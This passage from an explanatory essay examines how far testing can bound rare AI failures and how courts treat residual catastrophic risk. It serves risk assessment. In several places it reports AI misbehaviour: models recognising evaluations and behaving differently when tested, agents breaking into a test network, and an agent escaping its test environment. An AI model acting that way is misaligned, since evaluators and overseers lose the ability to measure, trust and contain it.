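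## What testing can show about rare events

The invented decision depended on figures that nobody had measured, such as the share of attacks that would get out of control. Testing a model can't measure that share, because it depends on pathogens and health services. Testing can show how often a model misbehaves and whether it has a dangerous ability, so more testing might reduce some of the disagreement between the three readings.

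### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and testers see no failure in *n* runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident, the testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

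*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* test runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Bounding the rate at one in 100 therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 4.7 million runs to bound the rate at one in a million. Greater confidence also requires more runs for the same bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that some models made no mistakes in a million-run test on arithmetic problems, and it puts the upper bound on their failure rate at 5.3 in a million, which corresponds to a 99% confidence interval.

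Three million runs would cost about $5.5 million at the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s average of just under $2 a run. A large developer could afford that, but the results would give little reassurance about a popular model. People send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). If a model is used one billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. To show that there will be no more than one a day, testers would need three billion clean runs, as many as the model's users make in three days. The developer would therefore learn more about such a fault in the first week after release than in any affordable test. Finding the fault after release may be acceptable if users can correct the mistakes it causes, but not if those mistakes are irreversible.

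The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing to find faults from testing to measure reliability. Red-teamers pick suspicious cases to find faults, so their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter one. Counting faults can also mislead. In a study of nine large IBM programs that Zhao cites, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

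Zhao also warns that 2,000 related observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A tester who rewords 30 prompts 100,000 times each will have three million runs, but may still know little about how the system responds to a prompt outside those 30.

### The rotavirus trials

Vaccine makers have run very large trials to look for one rare harm. Rotavirus, which infects the gut, was killing more than 400,000 young children a year around 2000, mostly in poor countries. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine made by Wyeth. In the trials before licensing, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

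Doctors then gave about 1.5 million doses in less than a year. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine. Wyeth withdrew it in October. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated.

Two companies developing new rotavirus vaccines therefore ran trials much larger than necessary to show that the vaccines worked. Merck tested RotaTeq on about 68,000 infants, and the trial plan allowed up to 100,000 if the evidence was still unclear at 60,000. GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix on about 63,000. In each trial, half the infants received a placebo.

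| Vaccine | Period after each dose | Cases among vaccinated infants | Cases among infants given placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq | 42 days | 6 | 5 |
| Rotarix | 31 days | 6 | 7 |

Even at this size, the Rotarix trial could not rule out a risk as large as the best estimate for RotaShield, because its 95% confidence interval ran up to about 2.2 extra cases per 10,000 infants. Monitoring of many more children after licensing found that both vaccines carry a small risk, which the CDC puts at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. Health authorities still recommend them because they prevent far more illness than they cause.

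The case for such large trials was strong in rich countries. About four million children are born in the United States each year, so a risk of one in 10,000 would give about 400 otherwise healthy infants a blocked bowel, which can require surgery. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year. The researchers knew which harm to look for and roughly how common it had been, so they could calculate how many infants to enroll. The companies could spread the cost over many years of sales.

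The balance was different in poor countries. Worldwide, rotavirus killed about one child in 300, a risk more than 30 times that of a blocked bowel from RotaShield. A vaccine that prevented even half of those deaths would have saved many more children than it harmed, yet the first replacement wasn't sold in America until 2006. Whether the delay was proportionate depended on which children would have received the vaccine.

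AI developers would find it hard to copy these trials. Doctors can confirm a blocked bowel with a scan or an operation, but nobody has a full list of the ways an AI agent can misbehave. Attackers also look for ways to defeat a model's safeguards, a problem the vaccine trials didn't have. Doctors still use both vaccines from 2006, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model within months. Zhao notes that a change of version can invalidate earlier evidence.

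Withdrawing RotaShield also worked because the cases came one at a time and doctors could treat most of them. Monitoring after release cannot limit the harm in this way if the first case is a pandemic.

### Why tests can't certify ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

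*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the standard study of how much testing it would take to show that a system almost never fails. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

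Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

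Systems that people use rarely and testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Computing has also become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but say that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and its ability to recognise a failure. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which helps much more with testing a model that a few hospitals consult occasionally than with testing one that answers a billion queries a day.

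A clean record supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, testers would first need a billion failure-free hours. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the test.

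A developer's past success is also limited evidence. If a method has worked on all *n* previous products and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it will work on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a company that had released ten models without a disaster would have an 11 in 12 chance of avoiding one with the eleventh. This assumes the new model is like the old ones, but the company has usually tried to make it more capable.

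Engineers had hoped to get around these limits by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one team are often hard for the others. Similarly, a prompt that fools one of an AI developer's safeguards may well fool the others, so three safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000 may together miss more than the one in a billion that independence would predict.

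### What engineers do instead

Engineers combine tests with other evidence. They keep critical systems simple, make small changes to designs that have already worked, and prove mathematically that a program has particular properties. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim about what a system can be relied on to do, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence justifies stronger claims, but the claims could still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some systems required.

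Safety standards partly reflect these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Other standards mainly prescribe good development practices. Littlewood and Strigini object that following these practices doesn't show that software has achieved a particular failure rate. They think a society that can't verify that a system meets its requirement should use the system with limited confidence, refuse to use it, or lower the requirement and openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk.

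Measurement is still worthwhile. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is feasible in at least some cases and helps to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the standard in British workplace law. A company that only follows a checklist may miss a worthwhile precaution that measurement would have revealed.

Most of the engineers' other evidence is weaker for frontier models. Nobody writes a model's billions of internal settings by hand, so there is no simple design to inspect. New models often differ greatly from their predecessors. A proof needs a precise definition of the property, and nobody has one for "never helps with a weapon".

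### Methods that reach further than plain sampling

AI researchers have developed several ways to learn about rare behaviour without running billions of tests.

The simplest method is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take past conversations, remove the old model's last answer and let the new model write its own. They point out that most evaluations give limited evidence about how often misbehaviour will occur in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes predictions based on about 1.3 million conversations. Half the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, although the worst errors were around ten times larger. Outsiders can do something similar with public chat records, though less accurately.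 But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, the simulation could miss 5,000 failures a day.

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the worst flood in a century. Testers can use it to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to prompts asking for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. A model may refuse such a prompt 9,999 times and comply once, so they estimated each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful answer, instead of recording only whether one attempt succeeded. They then ranked the prompts by this probability and extrapolated from the ten highest.

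The extrapolation works on a transformed scale. If *p* is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line as the number of prompts grows tenfold, then tenfold again. In the following invented example, testers measure the first two rows and forecast the others:

| How rare the prompt is | Its elicitation probability | Source |
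|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴, 10^(−2.7) and 10^(−1.8), and each exponent is two-thirds of the one before. A tester who had seen no harmful answer in 1,000 single attempts could still predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

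Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all their sample sizes. Their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same help. They extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most and assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompt as the testers.

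That last assumption can fail badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real prompts that had been flagged as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, in one illustration by a factor of about 60. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a million-prompt test will probably include none of them, and extrapolating from the other results won't predict how the model responds to them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple maze with traps, but they tested it only on fairly small models.

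Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct for it. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version. Suppose this version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original. If the answer appears in 100 of 500 runs, each appearance counts as one thousandth, and the estimate for the original is

(100 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 5,000

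In 500 runs of the original model, testers would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no rare events. Importance sampling matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also showed that trying each prompt only once can miss most of the prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when each was tried once, but when each was tried 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial model, and relies on another AI model to judge the answers. They tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before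 answering.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely extreme answers are without access to the model's internals. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth or so of answers, search near those prompts for others that produce even more extreme answers, and repeat. If each of six stages keeps one prompt in ten, the last group represents the most extreme one in a million. They could estimate some probabilities with as few as 200 tests. They studied only excessively long and repetitive answers, and generated prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn that their results are not estimates of how often such answers occur in real use.

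Each of these methods needs fewer test runs because it adds an assumption about untested inputs. None would reveal a kind of failure that the testers' score does not measure.

### Why a failed capability test is weak evidence

When a harm is rare because few people would attempt it, testers mainly need to know whether the model can help those who do. One success shows that it can, so testers needed only the first of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 break-ins on the Zero Energy network.

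A model's failure on a test proves much less than a success would, even if the test is good. By the rule of three, 30 failed attempts show only that the model's success rate is probably below one in ten. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all 30 attempts about one time in five. An attacker who tried 100 times with that model would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

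The bound also applies only to the tools and instructions that the testers used, and better ones can raise the success rate many times over, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's full ability. A model might learn a missing step from material that an attacker puts in the prompt. Attackers can keep trying new techniques for as long as the model is available, and downloadable weights stay available indefinitely. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, but real traffic only 5.4% of the time.

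Testers' failure to get dangerous help from a model is more informative when they have advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers only need to be better at this than the likely attackers. If experts fail with a version that has no trained refusals and has had extra training on the dangerous task, an amateur using the public version will probably fail too. This argument is weaker against a government with its own experts, and it mostly fails if attackers can download or steal the weights. It doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found. The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice allows for some error in the tests, but developers must still guess how large that error is.

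### What each reading gains from more testing

More testing helps the cost-benefit reading most when misbehaviour is fairly common. An estimate within a factor of 1.5 is accurate enough for most decisions about deleted records or false answers. For rarer faults, a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. Suppose each failure costs €10,000 and the model is used a billion times a day. After three million clean runs, the developer knows only that the loss is probably at most €10 million a day. Another three million clean runs would cost as much as the first and lower the upper bound to €5 million a day, which is worthwhile only if it could change what the developer does.

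This is a bigger problem for the precautionary reading, because no feasible amount of testing will remove doubt about a one in a billion failure. A regulator that wants testing to have a definite end must first say what failure rate it will tolerate, and then testers can work out how many runs without a failure they need. Releasing a model to a few users and gradually adding more will produce further evidence, but if each stage doubles the total use so far, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds of a failure at every stage. Gradual release is reasonable for harms that the developer can detect and repair, as doctors could with RotaShield, but irreversible harms call for restrictions that apply even when no failures have occurred.

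Under the capability-threshold reading, a success is very useful because one cheap run can show that a model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. A success also helps under the other two readings, since it settles one of the probabilities in the cost-benefit calculation and provides evidence for what was only a suspicion. But under the threshold reading, developers rely on failures to decide when to stop testing, and failures are weaker evidence. A developer whose model has failed 30 times should usually spend the next $10,000 on better tools and more skilled testers rather than on more runs of the same test.

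## How small a probability of catastrophe the law lets people ignore

Testing cannot reduce the probability of a catastrophe to zero, so every reading of "proportionate" needs a threshold below which a developer may ignore the remaining risk. German judges have considered this threshold most directly, in disputes over nuclear reactors and a particle collider.

### Kalkar and residual risk

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The plant was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a plant to be licensed only if its operator took every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. A court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set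 more definite rules for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and "must be lower as the type and consequences of harm become more serious". It also approved of the Act's reference to current science, because a law that relied on generally recognised technical rules would lag behind new knowledge, and fixed rules might hold safety back.

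Winter (2013) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* that under this standard, the authority must refuse a licence if engineers can't yet provide a scientifically necessary precaution. The authority must consider the views of dissenting scientists as well as the majority, and the operator must supply the necessary information. If the same rule applied to AI, the lack of an adequate test for a serious danger would count against releasing a model.

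But the court refused to demand absolute safety, because that would overestimate what people can know and rule out every licence for a technology. It told authorities to use "practical reason" instead. They may license a plant if current science and technology make serious damage practically impossible. The uncertainty that remains is residual risk, which all citizens must bear as a "socially adequate" burden.

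The court did not give a number for "practically impossible". According to Winter, specialists commonly understood it to mean that the worst accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment, had a probability below about one in a million per reactor per year. At a rate of one in a million, the 17 reactors licensed in Germany in early 2011 would together have had about a one in 1,500 chance of such an accident over 40 years.

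Residual risk is what remains after the operator has taken every precaution that science requires. An operator can't call a danger residual just because preventing it is expensive. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone*, by contrast, could disregard a small risk without taking further precautions.

### How a residual risk stops being residual

Lawyers criticised "practical reason" as vague within a few years of the judgment, and the boundary it set later moved. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, German regulators accepted that a meltdown with failed containment was more likely than they had assumed, so they allowed operators to release some radioactivity in a controlled way to stop the containment from exploding. In 2008, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that terrorist attacks on nuclear installations were not a residual risk and required precautions, even though nobody could calculate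 the probability of such an attack.

The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 led the German parliament to vote, by 513 to 79, to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. Kersten (2012) recounts in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* that the government's ethics commission accepted that the risks had not changed. But the accident had happened in a technically advanced country, and weeks later nobody could say how far the damage would extend. It had also shown how much risk assessments depended on assumptions, such as the maximum height of a tsunami.

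Kersten argues that parliament could reassess a known risk in light of this experience without discovering a new one. The German Federal Constitutional Court found the law largely constitutional in its *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016). Kersten is more critical of the politics. Parliament declared the risk unacceptable but let some reactors run for another decade, and its promise of "absolute priority" for nuclear safety hid the risk it was still accepting. The delay had a defensible reason, since a sudden shutdown could have threatened energy supplies and increased the use of fossil fuels. Calling the remaining risk "residual" tends to conceal this judgment about competing risks.

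### What the collider's opponents had to show

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some people feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km away, wanted Germany to use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy to levels older machines had already reached. She thought the Earth might otherwise be destroyed in less than five years.

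The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) restated the rule from *Kalkar* in stronger terms. The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and harm of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically impossible. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way for such harm to happen, or can't completely exclude one, the state must take precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

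She still lost, because the court required her to show that a danger existed before it would apply this rule. She had to give a coherent and technically adequate account of how the disaster would happen, and address the published arguments against it. Instead she relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she acknowledged nobody had published or worked out even in outline. She also could not simply demand that the state disprove her warning. The judges reasoned that this would let anyone stop any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it.

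The judges kept these requirements despite the size of the feared harm. They said the reactor cases were different because nobody there had disputed that lethal radioactivity existed, only whether engineers could control it. In the black hole case, most physicists ruled out the premises of the disaster, and the minority said only that nobody had refuted their models. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a German court later reached the same conclusion, relying on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports.

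Two opponents also sued in Hawaii. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their claim against the American agencies that had supported the collider. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Walter Wagner, one of the two, had no standing to sue. He needed to show a "credible threat of harm" that the defendants had caused and a ruling could remedy, and "speculative fear" was not enough. The American government was only an observer at CERN and did not control the collider, so the judges could not have stopped the experiments anyway. Their decision is not a precedent, and it contains almost nothing about the physics.

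Johnson (2017) argues in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that courts should examine such safety claims more closely. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate. After a leading theorist questioned that in 2004, CERN commissioned a new argument based on the survival of certain stars. All five members of its safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN.

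Johnson suggests that judges who can't assess the physics should look at who made the safety assessment, what they stood to gain, and how complicated their argument is. This would be useful for AI, where developers employ many of the people best able to test their models. The approach has limits because scientists are supposed to revise their arguments, and a person with an interest in the result can still be right. Suspicion of the assessors is a good reason to get an independent assessment, but it isn't evidence that an experiment is dangerous.

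### Why a tiny estimate may be unreliable

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

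In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total.

Flaws at that rate are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One safety argument for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far above the risk it was meant to bound. After the collider had been running for five years, researchers found and repaired a gap in the reasoning behind its safety assessment.

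The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues set at one in 1,000 for illustration. If it were one in a billion, the report's estimate would hardly change. They accept that nobody knows this number for the collider, but think anyone who assumes a very low value should have to justify it.

Critics also say that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. So they require a plausible mechanism before counting a remote possibility, much as the German court did.

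A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. An AI developer could combine evidence that a model lacks an ability with evidence that its safeguards work. These may not be fully independent, because a model that detects tests could behave differently during them, making both kinds of evidence misleading. A developer that claims a one in a billion risk would have to be almost certain that this had not happened.

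### How American law treats remote risks

In *Kalkar*, the operator had to show that serious damage was practically impossible, whereas American workplace law puts the burden on the regulator. In the *Benzene* case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut workers' permitted exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine judges, said the regulator must first find a "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but a one in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well.

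Those examples are a factor of a million apart. Between them, the agency may use cautious assumptions about cancer, in a passage that Johnson quotes, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". But the examples concern separate deaths. If eight billion people each run an independent one in a billion risk of death, about eight will die, but if they all share a single such risk, there is a one in a billion chance that everyone dies and otherwise no one does. Stevens did not say whether the shared risk would be significant.

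The National Environmental Policy Act is closer to a duty to test, because it requires federal agencies to study a project's significant environmental effects before approving it but doesn't stop them from approving a dangerous project. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had relied on a general policy statement about severe accidents to refuse to consider design changes that could limit the harm from such an accident at a plant near Philadelphia. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the policy statement was no substitute for careful consideration. An agency may leave out remote and speculative effects, but it needs a proper basis for calling them that.

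The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider the risk of a terrorist attack on a store for used nuclear fuel in California, partly because nobody could calculate the probability. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that an agency can't ignore a risk merely because it can't quantify it. The Commission was already spending heavily on protection against such attacks, which was hard to reconcile with calling them too remote to study. In 2009 the Third Circuit disagreed in a case about a New Jersey reactor, holding that the link between licensing a plant and a terrorist's crime was too weak to require such a study.

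Even in the Ninth Circuit, the duty is modest. According to ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), the judges accepted an assessment of a California laboratory for dangerous pathogens because the department had taken a "hard look" at a direct attack and reasonably judged that the threat of theft by outside terrorists was not significant.

Two changes in 2025 gave agencies more freedom. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' choices about what to study if they "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". It also held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells that the railway would serve. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act.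 Those regulations had expressly covered unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

Neither change overruled the nuclear cases. *Limerick* should survive better, because a severe accident would come from the reactor itself and the agency had refused to consider the alternatives at all. *Mothers for Peace* is more vulnerable because an agency can now argue more easily that a terrorist's actions are separate from the project, and it will probably win if it has studied them even briefly. The Act wouldn't apply to most AI releases, because private developers don't need federal approval for them.

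### Numerical limits in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is generally intolerable for a worker, as is a risk above one in 10,000 for a member of the public. It called risks below one in a million "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, employers must reduce the risk until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below the lower level, they must still take reasonably practicable precautions.

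Separate limits apply to accidents that kill many people. The Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable if a single industrial site has more than a one in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more. For accidents that kill 100 or more, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects new nuclear sites to stay below one in 100,000 a year, and its long-term objective is one in 10 million.

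These limits give different answers in the invented decision about a €2 million biological test. If the developer releases the model without the test, there is a one in 50,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Treat that as a yearly risk. Spread over the EU's 450 million inhabitants, it gives each person about a one in two billion chance of being killed, which is far below "broadly acceptable". The limits for large accidents are stricter:

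| Limit | Without the test: 1 in 50,000 | With the test and safeguards: about 1 in 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths, industrial site: 1 in 5,000 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 100 or more deaths, nuclear site: 1 in 100,000 | Above the limit | Within the limit |

A developer that adopted the nuclear limit would therefore have to run the test or reduce the risk another way, even though plain cost-benefit analysis favoured skipping it.

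Both limits are the same for 10,000 deaths as for 100. If the industrial limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in a million for 10,000 deaths and one in a billion for 10 million. Even if only 10,000 people could die, the invented model's risk would be 20 times the one-in-a-million limit. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites go further and require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times rarer. The sliding scale in *Kalkar* is compatible with either approach.

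### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want AI companies to state a tolerable level of risk, and others have proposed figures for the worst case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the chance of human extinction to about one in 100 million a year. With eight billion people alive, even that limit allows an expected 80 deaths a year. The British nuclear limit, applied to an accident that kills 100 people, allows one expected death in 1,000 years.

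The main objection to such a limit is that nobody can show whether a developer meets it. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI, and puts it at about 90%. Other researchers consider the danger negligible. Setting a limit of one in 100 million wouldn't settle that disagreement, and a developer could choose the experts whose estimates it liked. If the limit applied to each model separately, the total risk could also grow as companies released more models.

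Concern about how the public will read a risk figure can also discourage openness. Johnson reports that CERN's officials were told to say the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. They had reason to worry that the public would mistake an upper limit for an estimate. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), describes a limit that physicists did publish for the American collider. They wrote that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". With about six billion people alive, that limit would have allowed up to 1.2 million expected deaths.

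But publishing the number allowed another physicist, Adrian Kent, to criticise it. The team lowered the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped claiming to know what level was acceptable. Critics have much less to examine when Anthropic describes a catastrophic risk as "low" instead of "very low". Even an unreliable number can be useful if the company publishes its reasoning and doesn't treat the limit as proof of safety.

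### Where AI catastrophes fall

EU courts don't allow precautions against purely hypothetical risks, and German law tolerates the residual risks left after adequate precautions. A developer should therefore test for dangers that have some scientific support but lack adequate precautions.

An attack with a known biological weapon belongs in that category. Deadly pathogens are a known hazard, as radioactivity was at Kalkar, and the dispute is over how much a model would help someone use them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 could help, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small and too early to show otherwise. If the German ruling on terrorism is a guide, the risk isn't residual just because few people want to carry out such an attack.

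The evidence is weaker that a model could help design a new pathogen capable of killing millions. COVID-19 showed how much harm a new pathogen can do, so the possible harm isn't conjecture, but Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 could not help with novel weapons. This evidence is a reason to test each stronger model for that ability, but it gives little support for withholding Opus 5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test and the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have already shown that AI can carry out cyberattacks, so there is data behind the risk of an attack that causes great financial damage. An attack that kills thousands would need further steps, such as disabling hospitals or a power grid for long enough, and these need separate evidence because the Institute's test did not cover them.

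"Loss of control" covers events of very different severity. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an agent can escape from its test environment. There is much less evidence that AI could permanently end human control or cause human extinction. As with the collider, nobody has seen the disaster happen, and a complainant who argued only that nobody had disproved it would probably lose in the German court.

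Most physicists ruled out the premises of the black hole disaster, but in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These estimates don't show how this would happen, and they may be wrong. The recent escapes are evidence for the early steps only. Still, scientists are discussing this possibility and can't exclude it, so the German test would probably require the state to investigate it. An American plaintiff would still struggle to show a credible threat from a particular model.

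None of these dangers yet counts as a residual risk for the strongest models, because scientists haven't agreed which precautions are necessary or confirmed that developers have taken them. The term fits weaker models better. If a model can't follow a laboratory protocol even with good tools and expert help, its developer can reasonably leave the remaining chance of a pandemic untested. That judgment could change if someone found a better way to bring out the model's abilities, much as Chernobyl changed the German view of meltdowns.

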